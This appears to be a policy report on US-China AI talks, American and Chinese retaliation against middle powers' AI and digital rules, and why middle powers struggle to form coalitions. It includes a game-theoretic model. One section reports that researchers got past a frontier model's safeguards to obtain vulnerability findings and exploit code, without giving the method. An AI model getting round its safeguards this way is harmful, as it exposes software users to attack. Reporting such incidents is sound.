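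On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, with chip export controls not up for negotiation, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) closely matches the White House's account, except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither side gave a third country any part in the arrangement.

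So the rivals didn't need a go-between to start talking, but they have agreed on very little that anyone could verify. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen that week, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

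A warning about an accident doesn't require an inspector, because the country that receives it can take precautions whether or not it trusts the sender. But if the United States and China ever promised not to train a certain kind of model, they might want a third party to check, since either side could gain by cheating. They would first have to overcome China's objection to outside access. A verifier that could only test finished models couldn't detect a secret training run.

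Cold War history suggests that rivals may prefer to monitor each other themselves. In 1986 six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The United States didn't accept the offer. The following year, the two superpowers signed a treaty on nuclear missiles and used their own inspectors to verify it.

If a role did open up, Singapore would be a more plausible candidate than Britain, which Beijing would probably regard as too close to American intelligence. Singapore belongs to the network of institutes and works with both powers. In 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Convening researchers is much less than verification, but both sides have already accepted it from a middle power.

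### What could Britain's G20 presidency achieve?

Britain wants to broker an agreement that includes the United States and China. At the UN in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

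The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has since announced that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

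Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article from December, Krasodomski (2026) says Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China to join. The G20 includes both, but it works by consensus, so either could block a compact or remove anything that would bind its own developers.

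Agreement on the general principle looks possible. According to Thorbecke, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is almost the principle Burnham wants governments to endorse. Agreeing on independent checking will be much harder, for the same reason that agreeing on verification is.

Common testing methods and incident reports are more realistic goals, because Washington and Beijing have already begun to discuss them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that their dialogue would cover testing methods as well as alerts. As the network's coordinator, Britain could offer the G20 a text based on the guide that members finished in July. The Americans would recognise much of it, since the guide builds on NIST's draft. That might make it less attractive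 to China, which wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Britain would have a better chance if Chinese experts helped revise the text before ministers saw it.

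## How can the United States and China retaliate?

The United States can punish a country for regulating American technology companies in many ways, from letters of protest to cutting off chips and AI models. Since 2025 it has used or threatened most of them, mainly over digital taxes, competition law and rules on online content. AI rules have so far been a minor target, but the same measures would work against them. China also has strong measures and has used them on middle powers in other disputes.

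### Protests and visa bans

The mildest US response is to complain. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code in July anyway. In August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in Europe to lobby against the Digital Services Act, which the Trump administration regards as censorship of Americans.

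Visa bans go further because they punish individuals. On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act. The other four led organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was living legally in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

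Breton had also helped to negotiate the AI Act, but the State Department's complaint was about online speech. A similar ban could still damage AI oversight. Most frontier developers are in California, so an official or outside tester who couldn't travel there would find it harder to inspect a company's records or meet its engineers. Bans also have very little downside for Washington, since they don't raise prices for Americans or reduce American companies' sales.

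### Tariffs and trade investigations

Tariffs mostly hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI, which gives those exporters a reason to press their own government to give way. In late August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip sales against countries whose digital rules or taxes he considered discriminatory. The following week, the European Commission held back a fine it was about to impose on Google. The Hill cites a Reuters report that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had raised questions about the fine while the EU was waiting for a cut in American car tariffs. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

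Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices it judges unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. He has relied on Section 301 more heavily since the Supreme Court struck down his broadest tariffs in early 2026, as DW explains. The US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs these investigations, normally has to publish a notice, take comments and hold hearings before it acts.

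At the end of 2025, American officials made clear that they wouldn't lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its digital rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, refused. The next day, 16 December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services. The statement extended the threat to other countries that adopt "an EU-style strategy", and is reproduced in MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025). This could discourage governments from copying European law, including the AI Act.

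USTR also named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Most were large service firms such as SAP and DHL, but Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* notes that the list included Mistral. The United States could therefore respond to a European rule on American developers by restricting Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer.

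By April 2026 the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act. But in July the Commission used that law to fine Google €890 million for steering consumers to its own services. The next day Trump announced that the United States would open a Section 301 investigation and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission welcomed talks but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Euronews, 2026). USTR had taken no formal steps by 27 July (TrendForce, 2026), and it doesn't appear to have opened the investigation since.

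The United States has given other official reasons for the Section 301 tariffs it has imposed or proposed this year. The July tariffs, on more than 60 countries, concern goods made with forced labour. In November USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies over their manufacturing practices, with rates of 15% for the EU and up to 20% for China. Comments are due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News (2026), in *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*). The Commission has told Washington to respect the 15% ceiling in the EU-US trade deal, and the European Parliament has secured safeguards in case the United States breaks its commitments (Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*).

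Japan's AI law contains no penalties, yet Japan is also on November's list (Euronews, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the investigations behind these tariffs as an effort to replace those the Supreme Court struck down. A middle power that gave up an AI rule to avoid American tariffs might well face them anyway.

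### What can a trade agreement demand?

Canada gave way fastest. It had passed a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from digital services to Canadian users, which was expected to raise about C$7 billion over five years. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

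Canada gained little from the concession. On 1 August 2025, Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. He broke off talks again in October, this time over a television advertisement by the government of Ontario. Canada's government still went ahead with legislation to repeal the tax. Canada isn't on November's list of proposed tariffs, but that probably has little to do with the tax, because USTR had left Canada out of the underlying investigation.

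South Korea made a broader concession than Canada, which ended one tax. In its trade and investment deal with the United States, concluded in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy, as the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) notes. That promise can affect any later law, so an official in Seoul who drafts a duty for foreign AI developers now has to consider whether Washington will call it discriminatory.

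The promise didn't end the pressure either. In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told a congressional committee that he still hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). South Korea is also on the November list of proposed tariffs, but it has kept its AI Basic Act in force. Korean companies also wanted the grace period it allows on fines.

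### Losing access to chips

Trump's August 2025 threat included chips, which are hard to replace. Even countries that build their own models usually train them on American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings points out that this exposes the project to American jurisdiction.

The United States could restrict chip exports country by country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including some EU members, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. There is no public case of Washington denying chips to a middle power because of that country's digital or AI rules, probably in part because Nvidia and the American cloud companies would lose sales. Delaying a licence or adding a stricter condition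 to a cloud contract would cost these companies less, and the customer might never be able to prove that it was retaliation.

### The cut-off of June 2026

The United States has already shown that it can cut off foreign access to AI models. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. On 9 June it released two models built on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity and made Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, available to the public.

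At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, effective immediately. The order applied wherever they were and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company can usually tell roughly where its customers are, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while keeping its other models running.

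The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers used the method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The dispute was between the US government and an American company, and no foreign government had provoked it through regulation or anything else.

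### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice under American export law that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

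Commerce relied on "deemed exports" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in Boston, this can legally count as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the model's parameters or source code. This is similar to renting a computer from a cloud company, which Commerce has traditionally treated as a service outside these rules.

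The government could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would work, because the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later, before a court had settled the question. Anthropic had complied within hours, so the order took effect for customers abroad despite its doubtful legal basis.

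### How did access return?

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models, a share of its computing power for research, and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

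On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

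In under three weeks, Washington got a frontier developer to change a safeguard for customers everywhere. No middle power has publicly done anything comparable. Other governments had little part in the US effort. G7 leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI companies in France on 17 June but didn't discuss the order, according to RUSI.

A middle power can therefore lose access over a dispute in Washington even if it has regulated nothing, which weakens the argument that it should avoid AI rules to protect its supply. But the episode makes retaliation more credible. An order against one country would be easier to comply with than the June order because it could be based on location, and American customers would keep their service.

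Such an order would still do the United States some harm. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned in June that limits on frontier models could help Chinese rivals sell their own models abroad. RUSI expects cut-offs to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and towards building their own. Those alternatives wouldn't help a hospital or bank much on the first day of a cut-off, especially if it had built its software around one American model.

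### What could China do?

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over minerals. In April 2025, during its trade war with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, not just those in the United States, and some European car-parts makers had to stop production lines. In October China announced much wider controls, with special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips, but suspended them the next month as part of a truce with the United States.

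China has also aimed export restrictions at middle powers directly. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in September 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November. In January 2026, after a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they could strengthen Japan's armed forces.

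The United States and China can also retaliate more quietly, by shutting a country's companies out of their markets. Sweden banned the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. In July 2021, the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson won about 2% of a large 5G contract from China Mobile, compared with about 11% of an earlier one. Ericsson had publicly opposed the ban. This is the closest precedent for AI, because Sweden had made a security rule about technology and China punished a company that had no power to change it.

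China is not publicly known to have used any of these measures over another country's AI rules. When Australia, South Korea and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, China's foreign ministry objected that governments were politicising technology, but announced no economic penalty. China has had little reason to do more, because its leading developers earn far less in Europe than American ones do, and the EU hasn't publicly taken enforcement action against any of them under the AI Act. A large fine on Alibaba, which has more to lose in Europe, would be a better test of whether China would retaliate.

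China also has less power than the United States to cut off models. It could stop its developers from publishing new ones, but it couldn't take back open-weight models that foreign companies have already downloaded.

### Does pressure work?

Pressure worked best on Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and could drop its tax before collecting any money. It has worked less well on the EU. The Commission delayed Google's September 2025 fine by only a few days. It fined X €120 million that December, despite the dispute over steel tariffs, and fined Google again in July 2026. The AI Office has also continued its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

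American threats may have made it harder for the EU to relax its rules. Many officials in Brussels accept that regulation isn't helping innovation. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that they privately think open American attacks are more likely to hinder deregulation than help it. Politicians who might have supported a simpler law for European reasons don't want to appear to be following Trump's orders.

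If other ministers share the British business secretary's fear of losing access to frontier models, American pressure could have a large effect even if no one in Washington makes a threat. This effect would be harder to measure than fines or laws because it would consist of rules that governments never propose. It is probably strongest in smaller countries that are still deciding whether to regulate.

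### Why did the EU delay part of the AI Act?

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in late July 2026, is the EU's largest retreat on AI rules so far. Its changes suggest that it was not a concession to Trump, although critics could easily see it as one because the Commission proposed it in November 2025, when American pressure was growing.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
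|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" tools | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not delay the duties in the first two rows, where a delay would have helped American frontier developers most. The duties it postponed fall largely on companies that make or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European manufacturers, banks and employers. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

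In July 2025, long before the proposal, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Several governments wanted one too. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing what the standards required.

The Omnibus is therefore mostly a response to requests from European industry and to the missing standards. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act, and American companies that sell high-risk systems also benefit. But the EU refused requests from both European companies and Washington to pause the rules for general-purpose models.

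### Could the EU hit back?

The EU has a law for this situation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It followed a dispute in which China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. The instrument defines coercion as a foreign country using or threatening measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. Trump's demand in July that the EU reverse its fines or face a tariff comes close to that definition.

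The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member states then have about eight to ten weeks to decide whether the case involves coercion. This takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU then tries to negotiate, and if that fails, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict foreign services and investment, shut companies out of public contracts, or limit the protection of their intellectual property. These measures can target American technology companies directly, which ordinary tariffs on goods can't do.

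The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, and President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. It's hard to know how much the instrument contributed, since financial markets had also fallen and other governments were objecting.

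One weakness is that the full procedure could take more than half a year, while Canada gave way in two days and Anthropic's customers lost access to their models in an evening. Member states also have different interests. A country that exports many cars to America, or relies on American troops, may not want to escalate a dispute over an AI evaluation. Restricting American cloud or AI services would also hurt the European companies that use them.

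The instrument also doesn't cover every kind of pressure. Visa bans hardly affect trade or investment. June's order did affect trade, but it wouldn't have counted as coercion because the United States wasn't trying to change any European policy. Even where the instrument applies, it can only penalize a cut-off, not replace the missing model.

### Which rules provoke least?

American officials complain most about rules they consider discriminatory. The Digital Markets Act is easy to attack on these grounds because it applies only to a handful of very large platforms, most of them American. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply equally to Mistral or Alibaba, but in practice they fall mainly on American companies. The AI Office could answer that complaint better with a well-publicised case against a European or Chinese provider than with any wording in the law.

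Rules that match American state law are also easier to defend, because a developer that already publishes a safety framework for California can hardly call the same duty unworkable in Canada. This argument may persuade companies more than the White House, though, since Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing his administration to challenge state AI laws.

Requests for information should provoke less retaliation than restrictions, because the company keeps its customers. Washington would also struggle to argue that a government shouldn't see test results, since it asks a good deal of developers itself. Its framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August but hasn't published, is voluntary in name only, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A rule that requires the results at release would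 probably meet less resistance than one that demands the model beforehand. Britain's AI Security Institute lost its early access in September.

Large fines seem to provoke the most retaliation. Trump announced his investigation the day after Google's penalty, and most of his post was about money taken from American companies. A binding commitment from OpenAI or Anthropic would give him less to object to, and the Commission could reserve fines for a company that broke its commitment.

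## Why do middle powers find it hard to act together?

Canada and Britain have both taxed the revenue of large American technology companies. Canada dropped its tax under American pressure in 2025. Britain has kept its tax, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). In June 2026 Britain also banned under-16s from social media, which brought a warning from the US Embassy. Defending the taxes together would have made it harder for Washington to single out either country, but each government dealt with the Americans alone. A simple game helps explain why middle powers often act alone even when they want the same rule.

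### A game with five states

Suppose five middle powers all want frontier developers to put their models through independent tests. Developers would ignore the rule if only one or two states adopted it, but if three or more did, developers would have every model they sell tested. All five states would then gain 10 (in arbitrary units), whether or not they had adopted the rule. Any state that adopts the rule loses 4 to retaliation. The table shows how one state does, depending on how many of the other four adopt.

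| Other states that adopt | Result if it adopts | Result if it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | Stay out |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | Stay out |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Adopt |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | Stay out |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Stay out |

An outcome is stable if no state could do better by changing only its own choice. One stable outcome is that no state joins, because a state that joined alone would lose 4 and gain nothing. Another is that exactly three join. Each member gets 10 − 4 = 6 and would get 0 if it left, because the rule would fail. The other two states get 10 without joining and would get only 6 if they joined. A coalition of four or five isn't stable, because any member could leave, keep the benefit and avoid the retaliation.

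A coalition of three would be worth 38 in total, with 6 for each of the three members and 10 for each of the two outsiders. Each government would therefore rather be an outsider than a member, and none wants to go first. If all five wait for the others, they all get nothing.

Now suppose the United States offers one of the three members a side payment of 7 to leave, perhaps as a tariff cut or a guaranteed supply of chips. The member accepts, because 7 is more than 6. The other two are then each losing 4 for a rule that no longer works, so they leave too, and a payment of 7 has eliminated benefits worth 38.

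The payment could still fail if an outsider joins the coalition once it has shrunk to two. The outsider would get 6 instead of 0, and the rule would survive. The state that took the money would then have both its 7 and the full benefit. Washington therefore has good reason to make deals with the likely replacements too, or to act before they can pass a law.

### Does it help to share the cost of retaliation?

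Sharing losses can hold a coalition together when a superpower targets one member. If the superpower concentrates the full loss of 12 on one of the three members, that member ends up with 10 − 12 = −2 and leaves. If the three split the loss equally, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 and the coalition holds. Sharing makes no difference if every member already loses 4. In practice, partners could lend money to the targeted country's exporters, buy some of the goods it can no longer sell, or lend it computing power.

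If the three members shared the cost, each would still get only 6 by staying, which is less than the offer of 7. If all five states shared the 12, each would pay 2.4 and the three members would get 7.6 each, which is more than the offer. The two outsiders would have a selfish reason to contribute, since they would lose their 10 if the coalition broke up. But both would have to pay, because if only one did, the members would get exactly 7 and have no reason to prefer the coalition. Washington could also raise its offer to 8, which is more than the 7.6 members would get by staying.

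The EU has largely solved this problem among its own members by making the AI Act binding on all 27. Ireland can't opt out of the Act's rules on general-purpose models in return for an American investment, and Germany can't stay out while France takes the risk. No other group of middle powers has given up that much freedom to choose. Middle powers outside the EU benefit without sharing the risk whenever a safeguard that a developer adopts for Europe also reaches their citizens.

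The game is too pessimistic about retaliation because it treats all of it as a result of adopting the rule. A state such as Japan faces new American tariffs anyway, so it shouldn't count them as a reason to stay out.

### What came of Carney's speech?

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, described much the same problem at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He warned that countries that negotiate with a superpower one at a time end up competing to be the most accommodating. He proposed building coalitions issue by issue, "with partners who share enough common ground to act together". The former British foreign secretary Hague (2026) quotes this line with approval.

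Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that Carney's speech turned "middle power" from a description into a political doctrine, but that the gap between rhetoric and coordination showed within weeks. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting their NATO allies. Middle powers could still organise quickly when they shared an urgent problem. After the war disrupted shipping, Britain gathered more than 40 countries to discuss reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The disruption to shipping was already visible, whereas the harm from an untested AI model may never happen.

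Canada's efforts on AI produced a meeting and a declaration. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. Three days later, as the UN General Assembly's annual week of speeches began, Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Leaders of more than 20 countries backed its call for binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). They want mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a new UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

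Many countries signed the call, and a government that has signed in public will find it a little harder to oppose such rules later. But signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government. In the game, a state joins only when it adopts the rule and exposes itself to retaliation, which the call doesn't oblige anyone to do.

### What came of Britain's plan?

In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed that Britain work with other middle powers on AI. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* names France, Germany and Canada as the partners she had in mind. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI, Kendall (2026) proposed joint investment in parts of the AI industry where the partners are strong, and joint work on resilience, including AI security. She said that neither would weaken Britain's relationship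 with the United States. She also rejected calls to pause AI development as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

Britain has changed prime minister since then, but the policy has continued. In August, Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommended making "coalitions of the willing" an overarching goal. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, a Chatham House article from October, said that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

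The best-documented results so far are Britain's bilateral agreements. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their AI institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will share more information about frontier models, using intelligence channels for sensitive reports, and work on compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

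A month later Britain signed a statement with Norway, which Kendall's speech hadn't mentioned. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing, defence and the exchange of knowledge about what advanced models can do, and states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

These agreements may still help Canada hear about a dangerous capability sooner, and staff who have worked together will trust each other more in a crisis. But neither announcement commits the partners to a common rule for developers, or to help each other if one suffers retaliation. Middle powers sign many agreements with each other to reduce their dependence on the United States and China, and the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* has begun to collect them in a database. A developer has little reason to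 respond to one unless it affects sales.

### The pull of Pax Silica

Many middle powers joined an American coalition while they were discussing their own. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates among the early signatories. Australia and India joined before the EU did.

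The EU hesitated to join Pax Silica, a US initiative that France had compared to colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* explains that France and some other members wanted to know who would run the initiative and what say national governments would have through the Council of the EU. The Commission gave them guarantees on both points, and member states' representatives then approved the plan on 3 June without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative*, 2026). The Commission signed on 25 June, and officials presented the pact as a step towards Europe's own technological sovereignty (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

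Brookings thinks Pax Silica can protect members against Chinese pressure and improve cooperation on chips, minerals and energy. A government that joins gets some of these benefits without waiting for two other middle powers to move first, so joining is an easier choice than the game's coalition, even for a government that would have preferred the coalition.

The United States also uses these meetings to promote its view of regulation. At the June summit, it launched a declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said there that governments shouldn't approach AI mainly through restriction, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

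In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI declaration, but couldn't find out whether the State Department would send it. According to Brookings, the letter would tell them that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had signed up to both. But the letter doesn't name China, so Washington could use the same words against a middle-power group that set conditions for American developers.

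Membership in Pax Silica hasn't stopped the EU from applying its own rules, and the AI Office began formally questioning developers two months after the Commission signed. The pact is probably a bigger obstacle to new coalitions than to existing law. A Japanese or Korean minister considering joining a common testing rule now has to ask whether Washington would see it as breaking a commitment, and can avoid the question by doing nothing.

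### Who wants what?

The five states in the game have identical interests, which makes their problem easier than the real one. Real middle powers have different assets and want different things from AI, so a superpower can tailor its offer to each one. The table groups them roughly, and some countries belong in more than one row.

| Group | What it has | What it wants most | What could draw it away |
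|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-supply states (Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea) | Machines, memory chips and materials | Steady orders and protection from China | Trade terms and security guarantees |
| Large markets (the EU, India, Brazil) | Customers and data | Influence over products, and industries of their own | Lower tariffs or new investment |
| Gulf investors (Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE) | Capital, energy and sites for data centres | American chips and a return on their money | Export licences |
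| Poorer states (Kenya, Nigeria, Vietnam) | Growing markets, workers and sometimes minerals | Affordable AI and jobs | Cheap models and infrastructure |

States that supply chips have the most to lose from any measure that slows data-centre construction, because their companies sell the parts. Large markets can impose a testing rule at less cost to themselves, but they have more exports for a superpower to tax.

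Gulf investors share some of the developers' interests. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar own stakes in frontier developers, so a rule that delayed a profitable model would cost them money. Gulf states also need American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Washington didn't link the licences to a middle-power coalition, but they show what a side payment for staying out of one might look like.

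Poorer states often rank severe risks from frontier models well below other concerns. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June workshop, reports that many governments worry more about depending on foreign companies and being cut off. Their more immediate fears include AI replacing informal workers. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge University, so it would judge a proposed coalition partly by the effect on its factories. Protection from dangerous models alone would have little appeal in such countries, so a coalition would attract more interest if it also offered affordable access or warnings about cyberattacks on local banks.

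Stanford FSI adds that leverage may work only once, because a company or government that has been threatened will look for other suppliers or customers. The first state to use its leverage therefore gives up an advantage it can't easily recover, while its partners keep theirs. Stanford FSI also expects Washington to use bilateral deals to stop an independent group from forming. These deals suit the countries with the most to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, which are also the members a coalition most needs.

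### Common forms and recognised tests

The least demanding proposals save everyone work. For example, governments could agree on one form for reporting serious AI incidents, which a developer would fill in once and send to several regulators. They could build on the common reporting framework the OECD proposed in 2025. The form would need to record the model's version, what it did, what access it had and what the company has changed since.

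Mutual recognition goes a little further. If Canada required an independent test, it could accept one that a qualified British laboratory had already done, and Britain would do the same for Canadian tests. The EU has such agreements with Canada and Japan for electrical goods. An agreement on frontier models would also have to expire or update automatically, because testing methods go out of date quickly, and give each government the right to repeat a test if it doubted the result.

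These proposals avoid most of the difficulties in the game. Two countries are enough to start. Developers save money, so they have less reason to ask Washington for help. A country outside the agreement doesn't get the reports. The harm from retaliation might be close to zero.

Mutual recognition, in which regulators accept evidence prepared for each other, has little to apply to so far because almost no middle power outside the EU requires developers to test a model or report a serious incident. Most regulators would be offering to accept evidence they don't yet demand. Britain and Canada, for example, could agree on a standard without any developer having to meet it. Mutual recognition would become more valuable if one of them passed a law, because the other could then copy it and accept the same evidence.

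### Buying together

Governments are also customers, and Brookings wants middle powers to use their purchasing power. It estimates that public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6% of the bloc's GDP. Very little of that goes to AI today, but it includes spending on hospitals, railways and power grids that will increasingly depend on AI.

Under the Brookings plan, each government would commit a fixed share of its spending in certain categories for a fixed period. Japanese and Korean suppliers could compete for European contracts, and European suppliers could compete for Japanese and Korean ones. Members would get access to shared computing and technology in return for their contributions, and would lose it if they stopped contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so one country couldn't block them. Members could still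 make their own deals with American or Chinese companies, provided they didn't divert shared assets or weaken the group's security.

These terms directly address free riding. Suppose a state outside the coalition gained only 5 instead of 10 because it had no access to the shared contracts. It would do better to join and gain 6, so all five states would want to be members once the group existed. The rule would also survive a single departure, since four members would remain. However, one state would still have to go first for the group to form.

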